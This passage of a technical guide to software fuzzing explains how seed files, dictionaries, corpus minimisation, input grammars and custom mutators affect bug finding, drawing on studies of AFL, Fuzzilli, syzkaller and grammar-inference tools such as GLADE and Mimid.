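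## Choosing seed inputs and dictionary words

Seeds and dictionaries are optional, because a fuzzer with a working harness can generate its own inputs from an empty file. The best evidence for this comes from Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL.

### A JPEG from the word "hello"

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and had it fuzz djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images. Djpeg rejects that file at once. Within about a millisecond, AFL found that changing the first byte to 255 made djpeg take a slightly different path, although it still rejected the file. AFL kept that input and soon found that changing the second byte to 216 took djpeg further into its code. Those two bytes are the marker at the start of a JPEG. AFL assembled the tables that a JPEG needs after several hundred generations and several hundred million runs.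 The first valid image appeared after about six hours on an eight-core machine. It was blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall, and AFL quickly turned it into many others that were more interesting.

Zalewski set no options and gave AFL no information about images. The experiment worked because djpeg's checks gave feedback in small steps. He expected much less success with PNG files or substantial HTML documents, because when a program compares a long string in a single operation, a partly correct guess gives the fuzzer no feedback. The toy parser is closer to PNG, since it has four-byte chunk types and checksums.

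Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, in *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (2021), measured how much one valid seed file can increase code coverage. They used AFLFast, a variant of AFL, to fuzz readelf, which prints the contents of program files in Linux's ELF format. AFLFast covered less than 1% of the code when it started from a string of ordinary printable characters, and about 38% when it started from a single valid ELF file.

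### Where seeds come from

Chromium recommends taking valid files from the project's own test suite, or saved data streams if the code handles a protocol. Developers write tests to exercise different features, so these files tend to reach different code. The toy library's tests might include images with and without a palette. The tester could save each image twice, with the switch byte turning the extension on in one copy and off in the other.

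Some tests build their inputs in memory and never save them. Mozilla's *Fuzzing NSS* describes a tool that collects these inputs for NSS, the encryption library that Firefox uses. The tool relies on Frida, which can insert code into a running program. It starts a test program, intercepts chosen NSS functions and writes the data they receive to corpus files. One of these functions decodes ASN.1, the binary format of certificates, and another receives data from a network connection. Somebody still has to choose the functions, and Mozilla recommends adding suitable ones with each new harness. The recorded inputs cover only the features that the tests use.

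A tester without a test suite can make seeds by converting files. In The Fuzzing Project's *ImageMagick heap overflow and out of bounds read*, the tester had ImageMagick convert a PNG of a few pixels into every format it can both read and write. This produces a tiny seed for each format, but the seeds contain only features that ImageMagick writes. Public files are more varied. Herrera and colleagues crawled the web for 72 hours per file type and collected 2.9 million files in 14 formats. About a million remained after they removed exact duplicates and files over 300 kilobytes.

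Seeds can also come from earlier fuzzing campaigns. OSS-Fuzz publishes the corpora it has built for NSS, and Mozilla downloads them for its own fuzzing. The collection *afl-generated, minimized image test sets (partial)* contains AFL-generated images in formats from JPEG to WebP. Starting from such a corpus avoids repeating earlier work, but the fuzzer may find little new. Herrera and colleagues cite two studies that removed OSS-Fuzz's corpora from their experiments because discovery stopped almost as soon as fuzzing began.

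*Improving your fuzzer*, a guide for developers of Google's Fuchsia operating system, suggests adding individual inputs to reach code that a coverage report shows the fuzzer has missed. Language models can also write seeds, as in *ISC4DGF* (2024) and *Fuzzwise* (2025).

Many projects do none of this. When Herrera and colleagues looked at OSS-Fuzz, only 135 of 363 projects supplied any seeds.

### Building files for GStreamer

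GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* gives two reasons why Morales didn't use ordinary videos as seeds when he fuzzed GStreamer. Media files are often megabytes or gigabytes in size, which slows a fuzzer that goes over every byte, and the tools for shrinking them can break their structure.

The structure also makes MP4 files hard to mutate. An MP4 file consists of boxes, each with a size, a four-character type and some data, and boxes can contain other boxes. If the fuzzer inserts ten bytes into an inner box, the recorded sizes of that box and every box around it become wrong. Chunks in the toy format also have lengths, but they don't contain other chunks, so inserting bytes into one makes only its own length wrong.

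Morales therefore studied both the format and GStreamer's code for reading it, and wrote a program that builds MP4 files from nothing:

1. Generate a random tree, in which each node will become a box.
2. Give each node a type. Nodes with children get a type that can contain other boxes, such as a track, and the rest get a type that holds data.
3. Give each data box the minimum number of bytes its type needs, plus 4 to 16 bytes of filler.
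4. Calculate the sizes, with each box's size including the boxes inside it.

The filler lets the fuzzer put data into a box without changing any sizes. The generator picks both the tree and the types at random, so the boxes may not make sense together, but their sizes are consistent.

He produced about four million files this way and used the same approach for MKV, another video format. Most of the 29 vulnerabilities he found were in the code for these two formats, and several were in code for others, such as WAV audio and subtitles. He credits the generator with some of the most interesting vulnerabilities, which the fuzzer had not found before. He doesn't report a comparison with ordinary sample files. Earlier fuzzing had also missed most of GStreamer's code, so better seeds of any kind might have found some of the same bugs.

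### Cutting a corpus down

Small seeds help because the program usually processes them faster and a random change is more likely to hit something important. A random change has a 1 in 50 chance of hitting a given two-byte length field in a 100-byte image, but a 1 in 500,000 chance in a one-megabyte image.

Too many seeds also waste time, because the fuzzer first has to run them all. Herrera and colleagues gave 120,000 JPEG files to guetzli, a slow image compressor, and AFL averaged 0.84 runs a second. An 18-hour trial at that rate allows about 54,000 runs, so AFL never finished running the seeds and never started changing them. At 1,000 runs a second, running each of Morales's four million tiny files once would take over an hour.

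The usual remedy is to remove seeds that reach no code of their own:

```
edges(s) = the set of edges that seed s causes
choose the smallest set C of seeds such that
    the seeds in C together cause every edge
    that the whole corpus causes
```

Finding the fewest seeds that keep the same coverage is the minimum set cover problem, and no known method solves every case quickly. AFL's tool, afl-cmin, approximates the answer by finding the smallest file for each edge and then picking files until they cover every edge. Herrera and colleagues wrote OptiMin, which computes an exact answer and took 141 seconds on average, not counting the time to run the seeds. AFL++ has since adopted it. Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, had 62,726 seeds in OSS-Fuzz. Half were exact copies of others, and afl-cmin cut the rest to 145.

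A minimiser preserves coverage, but seeds can differ in ways that coverage doesn't measure. Suppose the toy corpus has a 404-byte image with 130 palette entries and a 782-byte image with 256, the most the buffer can hold. Both run the copying loop more than 128 times, which puts them in AFL's highest band, so afl-cmin treats them as equivalent and keeps the smaller one. To trigger the overflow, the fuzzer then has to add 381 bytes and correct the length, whereas the larger file would have needed only three more bytes and the same correction.

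Qian, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Peeling Off the Cocoon*, tested a similar loss. Their example function crashes if its input starts with "hello", and it checks one letter at a time. The corpus contains "abcde", "jello" and an empty file. All three fail on the first letter and so take the same path, and afl-cmin keeps only the empty file. The team then ran AFL++ from each seed 30 times, for up to 24 hours a run:

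| Seed | Runs that crashed | Average time to crash |
|---|---|---|
| "jello" | 30 of 30 | 135 seconds |
| "abcde" | 10 of 30 | 31,805 seconds |
| empty file | 9 of 30 | 40,605 seconds |

The tool PoCo switches off a check that no seed passes, minimises the seeds again and repeats. In an example with three seeds, the minimiser had discarded "jello", by far the best one. Once PoCo switches off the check on the first letter, "jello" gets further than the other two, so PoCo keeps it.

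On eight real programs the benefit was much smaller. PoCo kept 3 to 40 more seeds than afl-cmin, and the fuzzer then covered between 0.2 and 51.4 more edges on average. Qian and colleagues call the gains modest and note that PoCo takes extra time. Afl-cmin does discard some valuable seeds, but in these programs the fuzzer mostly reached the same coverage without them.

### What the seed studies found

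*Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (Rebert, Cha and colleagues, 2014) compared six ways of choosing a subset of seeds, using BFF, a fuzzer that gets no coverage feedback. According to Herrera and colleagues, the method used by a tool called Peach found the most bugs, although another method cut the corpus more. Peach's method does not actually compute a minimum set. A fuzzer without feedback can't build on partial progress, so it depends more on having useful material in its seeds.

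Klees and colleagues showed how strongly this depends on the fuzzer, in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018). They ran each combination of fuzzer and seed for 24 hours, generally at least 30 times. These are some of their median numbers of crashes:

| Program and fuzzer | Empty seed | One valid seed |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg, AFL without coverage feedback | 0 | 5,000 |
| nm, AFL | 448 | 23 |
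| nm, AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |

Without feedback, AFL found no crashes in the video processor FFmpeg when it started from an empty file, but it found thousands when it started from a valid video. With feedback, it did better with the empty file than with the video. The seed also affected comparisons between fuzzers. On nm, which lists the symbols in program files, AFLFast clearly beat AFL with an empty file, but the two performed about the same with a valid one.

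These figures don't show that valid seeds find fewer bugs. The study counted two crashes as different if their edge coverage differed, so one bug could count hundreds of times.

Herrera and colleagues counted bugs instead, sorting the crashes by hand where the test programs had no list of known bugs. They ran AFL on 21 target programs, some of them with more than one file format, and AFL++ on 15 of the 21, with 30 trials of 18 hours for each corpus. The whole experiment took 33 years of processor time. These are AFL's average results for some of the programs, as the percentage of code regions covered:

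| Program | Files before and after afl-cmin | Empty seed | All files | Minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poppler (PDF) | 99,986 → 2,273 | 1.5% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| guetzli (JPEG) | 120,000 → 463 | 31.1% | 67.3% | 73.1% |
| libxml2 (XML) | 79,032 → 132 | 10.6% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| A JSON parser | 19,978 → 149 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |

According to Chromium's guide, seeds can often increase coverage tenfold. That holds for Poppler but not for the JSON parser, whose format is simple enough for AFL to discover without seeds. If anything, the table understates the value of seeds, because the "empty" seed for eight of the 14 formats was a small handmade file with a valid header.

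Minimised corpora were generally the best for finding bugs. The choice of minimising tool made no significant difference, although afl-cmin's corpora were on average nine times as large as OptiMin's. Two bugs in Poppler turned up only in trials with minimised corpora. Seven fuzzers had missed both bugs in earlier tests of the same collection of programs, despite running for more than 200,000 processor hours in total.

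The empty seed was the most likely to miss a bug, but it was fastest or joint fastest for 21 of the 41 bugs it found. One was an endless loop in libtiff, a library that reads TIFF images, caused by a list of image directories that leads back to itself. The empty seed found it in 11 of 30 trials, and no other corpus found it more than once. Herrera and colleagues suspect that mutating valid images broke their existing lists, so the library rejected the files, while AFL could build a malformed list from scratch. They recommend also running the fuzzer with the empty seed to find shallow bugs.

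Results with ready-made seeds need careful interpretation. ISC4DGF reports that AFL reached bugs in the Magma benchmark faster from Magma's own seeds than from random ones. But Herrera and colleagues found that three of Magma's seeds were regression tests for bugs in the benchmark and trigger those bugs without any mutation.

Newer studies show the same pattern in other kinds of program. *Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing* (2024) used Java programs as seeds for testing the virtual machines that run them. Well-chosen subsets performed better than the full set, but random subsets could perform worse. Coverage was a poor guide for choosing seeds, possibly because much of the code a seed reaches is unrelated to the inconsistencies these tests are meant to find. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) compared three fuzzers for Rust and again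 found that their relative performance depended on the seeds.

### The arithmetic of a dictionary

A dictionary supplies fragments instead of whole files. For AFL and libFuzzer it is a text file with one entry per line, such as `palette="PLTE"`. Suppose the toy parser reads a chunk's type as a single 32-bit number and compares it with PLTE:

```
blind guess:  256^4 = about 4.3 billion tries
              at 10,000 runs a second: 5 days

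dictionary:   50 words * 200 positions = 10,000 tries
              at 10,000 runs a second: 1 second
```

Both figures are idealised. The blind-guess figure applies only if the fuzzer changes just the right four bytes, and the dictionary figure applies only if it just places words. In practice, the fuzzer uses many runs for other changes. The gap is still so large that spending a few minutes on a word list can be worthwhile.

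Feedback also matters when an input needs two words. If no new code runs until both are in place, the fuzzer has 10,000 × 10,000 combinations to try, which takes nearly three hours. If the first word alone makes new code run, the fuzzer saves that input and needs only another 10,000 tries to find the second.

The same effect can make the dictionary unnecessary. If the parser compares the type one byte at a time, as in libFuzzer's HI! demonstration, the fuzzer needs at most 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 for the whole word. Even if it has to try all 200 positions, it needs 204,800 tries, which take about 20 seconds.

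Comparison tracing helps when the parser checks all four bytes at once. Suppose the input contains XXXX where the type belongs. The fuzzer records that the program compared XXXX with PLTE, finds XXXX in the input and replaces it with PLTE. This takes a few runs and requires no knowledge of the format.

Herrera and colleagues' data include an example of this in libpng, the standard PNG library, where one location requires a chunk of type sRGB. Starting from the "empty" seed, AFL never reached that location in 30 trials, while AFL++ with comparison tracing switched on reached it in about 20 minutes on average. The two fuzzers differ in other ways too, so tracing may not explain the whole gap.

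Tracing reveals a word only when a run reaches the comparison, and it can't find XXXX in the input if the program decompressed or otherwise transformed the data first. It can also miss words that a parser looks up by hash value, because the parser may never compare the words themselves.

### SQL keywords and automatic word lists

Languages such as SQL, the database query language, are a harder test because a statement needs several words in the right order. In *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way* (2015), Zalewski spent about five minutes copying the reserved words from the documentation of SQLite, a widely used database library. AFL found a fair number of bugs using this dictionary and one seed that created a table, inserted a row and read it back.

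He then remembered that SQLite's developers had written a large set of test cases. He extracted the SQL statements and minimised them, which left about 550 files averaging 220 bytes. A second run from these files quickly found more. He collected 22 crashing inputs with about 30 minutes of human work, on a program already known for thorough testing. In a message to security mailing lists, *several issues in SQLite (+ catching up on several other bugs)*, he picked out three of the bugs and described the other 19 as probably less interesting. Some of those could only crash the program, and others needed privileged commands.

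Zalewski didn't run AFL without the dictionary, and he changed the seeds before the second batch, so the result can't be credited to the dictionary alone. The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, plots coverage with and without a few HTML keywords and finds that the keywords help, but this is a teaching example with 5,000 inputs. SQLite now has a repository with seed files for AFL and an enlarged SQL dictionary.

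Tools can also extract words automatically. AFL flips the bytes of each seed in turn and checks how the program's path changes. If flipping any of several neighbouring bytes has the same effect, they probably form one word. AFL's manual says this works for some formats but isn't nearly as good as a supplied dictionary. A companion library, libtokencap, captures the strings the program compares while it runs. AFL++ can collect constant strings when it compiles the program, including those in comparisons that no run has reached yet.

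A list made this way would still lack some of what a person puts in. Zalewski's *AFL dictionary for SQL* includes " abs(1)", with a leading space, brackets and an argument. A tool that collects strings from comparisons might find "abs", but the fuzzer would still have to find the syntax for calling it.

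## Describing the input format with grammars and custom mutators

Inserting the right word achieves little if the change breaks something else in the input. Suppose an input has to meet 20 constraints, such as balanced brackets, correct lengths and declared names, and a random change leaves each one intact with probability 0.9:

```
20 constraints:  0.9^20 = 0.12    12% of changed inputs stay valid
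60 constraints:  0.9^60 = 0.002   0.2% stay valid
```

The share of valid inputs falls quickly as a format gets stricter, although the figures are invented and real constraints don't break independently. The program rejects invalid inputs early, so most runs test only the code that rejects them. People can raise the share of valid inputs by describing the format to the fuzzer, in more or less detail.

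### Unpack, change, repack

A custom mutator is hand-written code that changes inputs using knowledge of their structure. Fuchsia's guide gives the example of a library that first decompresses its input. Changing bytes in the compressed input either makes decompression fail or alters the contents in ways the fuzzer can't relate to the change. The custom mutator therefore decompresses the input, lets libFuzzer's ordinary mutation function change the result, and compresses it again.

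The same approach gets past the toy parser's checksum:

```
mutate(data):
    switch = data[0]
    split data[1] onwards into signature and chunks
    if that fails: return ordinary_mutation(data)
    pick a chunk at random
    chunk.payload  = ordinary_mutation(chunk.payload)
    chunk.length   = size of chunk.payload
    chunk.checksum = checksum(chunk.type, chunk.payload)
    return switch, signature and all chunks, joined together
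```

The first byte stays separate because the harness uses it to turn the extension feature on or off. If the fuzzer inserts three bytes into the palette of a 256-entry image, the mutator corrects the length and checksum, and the file triggers the overflow.

To write such a mutator, the tester has to know how chunks are laid out, how to compute the checksum and which bytes it covers. Making a special build that skips the checksum test takes less work, but the mutator leaves the library unchanged, so any file that crashes the library during fuzzing is one that an attacker could send. A mutator can recompute a checksum, but it can't repair a digital signature without the private key.

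The toy mutator is about ten lines long, and one for a format with nested parts, such as MP4, would be longer. A mutator also has to be updated when the format changes. If the developers change the checksum to cover the length field and nobody updates the mutator, the parser will reject every chunk the mutator touches. This failure is easy to miss because nothing crashes and the fuzzer keeps running at full speed.

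### Rules for whole inputs

The toy mutator treats each payload as plain bytes. That doesn't work for a programming language, where almost every character is part of the structure. A context-free grammar describes such a language as a set of rules, each of which replaces a symbol with a sequence of other symbols or pieces of text. Here is one for a tiny part of SQL, where a vertical bar separates alternatives:

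```
query  -> SELECT expr
expr   -> number | expr + expr | abs( expr )
number -> 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 9
```

To generate an input, the fuzzer starts with *query* and keeps replacing symbols, choosing among the alternatives at random, until only text remains:

```
query
SELECT expr
SELECT abs( expr )
SELECT abs( expr + expr )
SELECT abs( number + expr )
SELECT abs( 1 + expr )
SELECT abs( 1 + number )
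SELECT abs( 1 + 2 )
```

These steps form a tree, with *query* at the top and the text at the bottom. The fuzzer can also use such trees to change existing inputs, by replacing the part under one *expr* with the part under an *expr* from another input. If the second input is `SELECT 3 + abs( 4 )`, replacing the 2 with its whole expression gives `SELECT abs( 1 + 3 + abs( 4 ) )`. The brackets still balance, which cutting the text at random positions would not ensure. *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes two fuzzers for JavaScript that work on trees. LangFuzz replaces parts of one program with parts of others or with newly generated code, and Nautilus adds coverage feedback to a grammar.

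Writing a grammar requires knowing the syntax of the whole language, or at least of the part worth testing. A complete grammar can be large. In several published grammars, Arefin, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting*, count the symbols that have their own rules and find 37 for the scripting language Lua, 87 for C, 174 for C++ and 319 for the database MySQL. For popular languages, testers can often download a grammar written for a parser. Other formats have no machine-readable description. Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, note that the specification of Java's class files is 268 pages long, and that the input syntax of Flex and Bison, two tools for building parsers, has only informal documentation.

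A grammar written for a parser may also be a poor generator. Its rules are context-free, meaning that each applies regardless of what surrounds the symbol it expands, so they can't require two distant parts of an input to agree. XML, for example, requires each closing tag to have the same name as its opening tag, but names can be anything, so a grammar usually lets the two differ and leaves the comparison to later code. *Input Invariants* (Steinhöfel and Zeller, 2022) reports that of 10,000 strings generated from an XML grammar, exactly one contained a matching pair of tags. The toy format has a similar problem with lengths, because a context-free grammar would need a separate rule for each of the 65,536 values that the length field can hold.

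### Names, lengths, types and the order of calls

Steinhöfel and Zeller address this by adding constraints to the grammar. In their language, ISLa, users can state that a program must define a variable before using it, that the file name field in a TAR archive is 100 bytes long, or that one field is the checksum of another. A solver then finds values that satisfy the constraints. They report that a few constraints are enough to make every generated input valid in their test languages while keeping the inputs varied. Users add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that addresses the most common error from the program under test.

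Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built by Groß and colleagues, replaces the grammar altogether. It targets the just-in-time compiler in a browser's JavaScript engine, which translates frequently run code into fast machine code based on what it has observed so far. If a function has always received arrays of decimal numbers, the compiler produces code for such arrays, with a check that the assumption still holds. In one of the vulnerabilities they found, the compiler removed a second check because it assumed that nothing could change the array after the first. A program could run code between the first check and the place where the second had been, and so change the array's type. The machine code then treated a number chosen by the attacker as a memory address.

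To trigger a bug like this, a program must be syntactically correct, run the same function many times without an error, and then do something different. JavaScript fuzzers often wrap each statement in a try-catch block so that an error doesn't end the run, but the compiler optimises such code differently. When Groß and colleagues added these blocks to programs that had triggered bugs, most of the programs stopped triggering them.

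Fuzzilli therefore works on programs in its own intermediate language, FuzzIL, and translates them into JavaScript to run them. A FuzzIL program is a list of instructions, and each instruction takes only variables as inputs and stores its result in a new one:

```
v0 <- LoadString 'abc'
v1 <- LoadInt 2
v2 <- BinaryOperation v0, +, v1
```

An input mutation could replace v1 with v0 in the last line, so that the program joins the string to itself. An operation mutation could change the plus to a minus. Fuzzilli can also copy an instruction and those it depends on into another program, or generate new code that uses the existing variables. Every mutation preserves five rules, including that a program defines each variable before using it and closes each block it opens. Tree-based mutations don't guarantee this, and they can waste runs on differences in style. For example, a function that stores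 42 in a variable before adding it has a different tree from one that adds 42 directly, but the compiler treats them almost identically.

These rules don't prevent type errors, such as calling a number as if it were a function. Fuzzilli reduces them by estimating the type of each variable when it generates new code, and by keeping only programs that finish without an uncaught error. Between 50% and 75% of the programs it generates are correct.

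Fuzzilli's developers had to define an instruction and write a code generator for each language feature they wanted to cover, and list the types of JavaScript's built-in objects. They also modified each engine so that the fuzzer could communicate with it. This takes much more work than writing a grammar, but others can reuse the result. Doyensec's *Fuzzing JavaScript Engines with Fuzzilli* (2020) describes a tester who started with a JavaScript grammar. The tester could measure coverage but had no convenient way to mutate JavaScript source, so they used the measurements only to review code and adjust the grammar by hand, and later moved to Fuzzilli.

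The order of calls matters even more in an operating system's kernel, which programs use through system calls. Syzkaller, a fuzzer for Linux and other kernels, generates sequences of these calls from descriptions such as these, slightly simplified:

```
open(file filename, flags flags[open_flags]) fd
read(fd fd, buf buffer[out], count len[buf])
close(fd fd)
```

In the first line, *open* takes a file name and some flags and returns an *fd*, or file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. *Read* needs an *fd*, so syzkaller can place an *open* before it and pass on the result. The third argument of *read* must equal the length of the buffer. Without the descriptions, the fuzzer would pass random numbers as file descriptors, and the kernel would immediately reject nearly all the calls.

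Whoever writes a syzkaller description has to know each system call's arguments and permitted flags, the layout of any data structures, and which calls produce values that other calls need. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and one of them, *ioctl*, accepts different commands for each device driver. Somebody has to describe a new driver's commands before syzkaller can test them properly, although language models have begun to do some of this work. By 2021, syzkaller's public dashboard listed hundreds of bugs in Linux.

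### How much a description adds

Ideally, an experiment would run the same fuzzer twice, with the same seeds and for the same time, once with the format description and once without it. Published comparisons usually change more than the description.

Bastani and colleagues compared a grammar-based fuzzer with a simple random fuzzer and with AFL. They counted the lines of code that each one reached with valid inputs, beyond those the seeds had already covered, and the grammar-based fuzzer reached up to six times as many. Counting only valid inputs makes sense if the tester needs them, for example to compare the output of two compilers, but it leaves out the error-handling code that AFL reached with invalid ones.

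The results of Superion, a version of AFL that mutates syntax trees, depend heavily on the seeds. Its developers reported that it raised line coverage of JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, from 52.4% to 78.0%. The original seeds were unpublished, so Groß and colleagues repeated the test with a public set that started at almost the same coverage, 52.0%. Superion raised it to only 53.5%.

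They also compared Superion with Fuzzilli on three engines, running each fuzzer five times for 24 hours on 100 processor cores. Superion started either from the full public set, which consists largely of browser developers' own test cases, or from random subsets that covered 17% of the engine. Fuzzilli started from a single line of JavaScript. The table gives the average percentage of branches covered:

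| Code measured | Full seed set alone | Superion, full set | Superion, subsets | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScriptCore, whole engine | 44.6 | 46.7 | 28.1 | 43.7 |
| V8 (Chrome), whole engine | 35.2 | 36.2 | 23.1 | 30.6 |
| SpiderMonkey (Firefox), whole engine | 36.5 | 39.0 | 23.7 | 30.5 |
| JavaScriptCore, compiler only | 56.8 | 57.7 | 49.4 | 59.2 |
| V8, compiler only | 53.3 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 53.5 |
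| SpiderMonkey, compiler only | 59.3 | 60.5 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

Fuzzilli, with its built-in model of the language, covered about as much of the compiler code as Superion did with a large collection of test files. Across the whole engines, the test files alone covered more code than Fuzzilli did. People supplied the knowledge of the language in both cases, as a model for Fuzzilli and as examples for Superion. The two fuzzers differ in too many ways for the table to show how much the intermediate language contributed.

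The bugs that Fuzzilli found are better evidence of its value. Over six months, in week-long sessions on about 500 cores, it led to the discovery of 17 confirmed vulnerabilities, all related to just-in-time compilation. They were at least 16 months old on average, so the browser developers' own fuzzers had missed them for a long time, even though those developers had written many of the test cases in the seed set. Groß and colleagues didn't run another fuzzer for six months on the same hardware, so the amount of computing time may partly explain the results.

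### Inputs the author did not imagine

A description can also prevent the fuzzer from finding a bug. Suppose the toy format's specification allows between 1 and 256 palette entries, and someone writing a grammar copies that limit into a rule. Every generated palette is then valid, so none can trigger the overflow. A less precise grammar that leaves the number of entries open lets the fuzzer find it.

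The endless loop in libtiff is a real bug of this kind. A generator that writes each image directory after the previous one, as programs normally do, never produces a circular list.

Fuzzilli deliberately produces only syntactically correct programs, so it hardly tests how a JavaScript parser handles errors. Groß and colleagues accept this because they consider the parsers simple and aren't looking for bugs there. The same decision would be a mistake for Mbed TLS, where the certificate parser is one of the main targets.

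Testers can reintroduce malformed inputs in several ways. The simplest is to generate a valid input and then let an ordinary fuzzer change its bytes, as Morales did with his MP4 files. A custom mutator can also skip its repairs some of the time. If the toy mutator leaves the old checksum in place in one run out of ten, the fuzzer still tests the code that handles a wrong checksum. Testers can also run a second fuzzer that has no description of the format and have the two fuzzers exchange inputs that reach new code.

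Another method is to break one rule at a time. An input that breaks only one rule is good for finding a missing check, because no other error makes the program reject it first. Blind changes seldom produce such inputs in a strict format. With the figures from the start of this section, the chance that a change breaks exactly one of 60 constraints is 60 × 0.1 × 0.9^59, or about 1.2%. A generator that satisfies 59 constraints and violates the remaining one produces such an input every time. For the palette, this means adding to the rule an alternative that allows far too many entries. The grammar's author still has to decide which rules to break, but can go through the grammar line by line instead of guessing where the bug is.

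Fuzzilli leaves some room for errors by using its type estimates only when it generates new code. Its other mutations generally ignore them to keep the programs from becoming too uniform. Its documentation sets a target of more than 50% correct programs. In syzkaller, the description of a file descriptor can include special values such as -1, which is never a valid descriptor, and the fuzzer sometimes uses one instead of the result of *open*.

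### Learning a grammar from yes-or-no answers

Since writing a grammar takes so much work, researchers have tried to infer one automatically. GLADE, the tool that Bastani and colleagues built, needs a few valid inputs and a way to run the program and see whether it accepts a given input. It doesn't need the source code. Their example is a simplified XML whose only tag is `<a>`, with the single sample `<a>hi</a>`:

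1. GLADE guesses that the whole sample can repeat. It tests the empty string and `<a>hi</a><a>hi</a>`, and the program accepts both, so it keeps the guess.
2. It guesses that the text between the tags can repeat. The program accepts `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`, so it keeps this guess too. It drops others, such as repeating only the final bracket, because the program rejects the test strings.
3. It splits the text into "h" and "i" and finds that each can appear alone.
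4. It tests whether the tagged element and the text inside it can take each other's place. They can, so it merges the two into one symbol, and the grammar now allows tags inside tags to any depth.
5. It tries other characters in place of "h" and "i" and finds that any letter works.

The result is the correct grammar for this small language. But each guess is based on a handful of test strings, and a wrong rule can pass all of them. *Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow* (2019) also cites a proof by Angluin and Kharitonov that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can learn every context-free grammar from a reasonable number of yes-or-no questions. The proof doesn't rule out success on particular languages, so the quality of a tool like GLADE has to be measured.

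Researchers evaluate an inferred grammar by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs generated from the grammar that the program accepts, and recall is the share of valid inputs that the grammar accepts. A grammar that allows only the original sample has perfect precision but almost no recall, while one that allows any string has perfect recall but almost no precision. The F1 score combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), which is high only if both are high. GLADE's reported F1 scores were 0.90 or higher.

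In *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, a replication study, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022) rebuilt GLADE from its published description, which took about six person-months. They got much lower accuracy scores, even on some simple languages, and found that some of the original scores had been calculated against the wrong language. For several real languages, their version produced grammars that were megabytes in size because they mostly listed individual inputs instead of general rules. This had been hard to notice because the original software stored its grammars in a format that other tools couldn't read.

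Bendrissou and colleagues at first assumed that their failed replication contained a mistake. But Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen had tested the original GLADE against their own tool, Arvada, in *Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars* (2021). Arvada's recall was on average five times as high and its F1 score three times as high, with nearly the same precision. So GLADE's low recall wasn't just a result of the rebuilding. The replication doesn't overturn the coverage results, because a fuzzer can still generate inputs from a huge, repetitive grammar. Bendrissou and colleagues call such grammars acceptable for fuzzing but bad for anyone who wants to learn the format from them.

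The replication's test data is also flawed. Arefin and colleagues found many duplicates among its 1,000 inputs for each language. For a language of integers, 515 of the inputs were the single character 0, so a grammar that accepted only 0 would have 51.5% recall. For MySQL, 287 were empty.

Arefin and colleagues then tested newer tools on 17 languages without such duplicates. On the ten small ones, the three best tools had average F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.88. On the seven larger ones, their own tool, XVADA, averaged 0.47 and the next best 0.12. XVADA's scores ranged from 0.99 for Liquid, a language for web page templates, to 0.18 for C++, which took 40 hours. They fuzzed a Python version of Liquid with the inferred grammar and found five bugs, all since fixed. They don't report how many an ordinary fuzzer would have found.

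Scores also depend on how researchers choose the test inputs. In *Incremental Context-free Grammar Inference in Black Box Settings* (2024), the measured precision of one tool on a small version of C ranges from 0.22 to 0.88, depending on the method used to generate inputs from the inferred grammar. Methods that favour short, shallow inputs miss errors in the deeper rules. Bettscheider and Zeller (2026), in *How Good are Input Grammar Miners*, found the same problem in earlier evaluations. Arvada's precision on the same small C was 75% when they looked at grammar elements one at a time, but 46% for chains of five nested elements. Fuzzers need these deep combinations because the program's developers are less likely to have tested them.

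### Reading the grammar off the parser

Tools that can observe the program's code have more to work with. Mimid, which Gopinath and colleagues describe in *Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow*, relies on the way people usually write parsers by hand, with one function for each kind of element. It runs the parser on sample inputs and records which function reads each character. Take the JSON text `{"abc":123,"xyz":[]}`. A function called *json_raw* reads the opening brace and calls *json_dict*, which handles the keys and calls *json_raw* again for each value. The nesting of the calls gives the tree, and the function names become the names of the rules:

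```
json_raw -> " json_string | [ json_list | { json_dict
          | json_number | true | false | null
```

Mimid then looks for repeated patterns and widens the tokens, for instance from the letters in the samples to all letters. People can read the resulting grammar and correct errors like those in the published JSON grammar. Its rule for numbers allows any string of digits, signs, points and the letter "e", including "+-.", which isn't a number. Its rule for characters that may follow a backslash includes "n" for a new line but not "u", which introduces a character by its code number. *Generating Inputs for Grammar Mining using Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (2025) points out that Mimid can miss a feature of the parser if none of the samples use it, and proposes generating the samples automatically.

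Stalagmite, described in *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025), needs no sample inputs because it analyses the parser's code to determine which inputs it would accept. On seven of nine parsers, its precision and recall were both above 99%. Bettscheider and Zeller found that Mimid and Stalagmite handle deeply nested inputs better than Arvada does, but still have difficulty with complex parsers, such as the one in the small JavaScript engine mjs.

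The advantage of a grammar inferred from the program over one written from the specification is that it describes what the program really accepts. If the toy library had no checksums, inference could reveal that it accepts palettes of any length. With checksums, GLADE would infer very little. It could repeat or remove whole chunks, since each chunk keeps its own correct checksum, but the library would reject nearly every change inside a chunk. Mimid could identify where each field begins and ends, but a context-free grammar can't express that a chunk's last four bytes depend on its payload.

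Steinhöfel and Zeller's companion tool, ISLearn, looks for such relations. It tries each pattern from a catalogue of common ones on the parts of the sample inputs, and keeps those that hold in every sample and lead to inputs the program accepts. People wrote the catalogue, so the tool can discover where a format uses a known kind of relation, but somebody has to add new kinds by hand.

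## Finding and removing fuzz blockers

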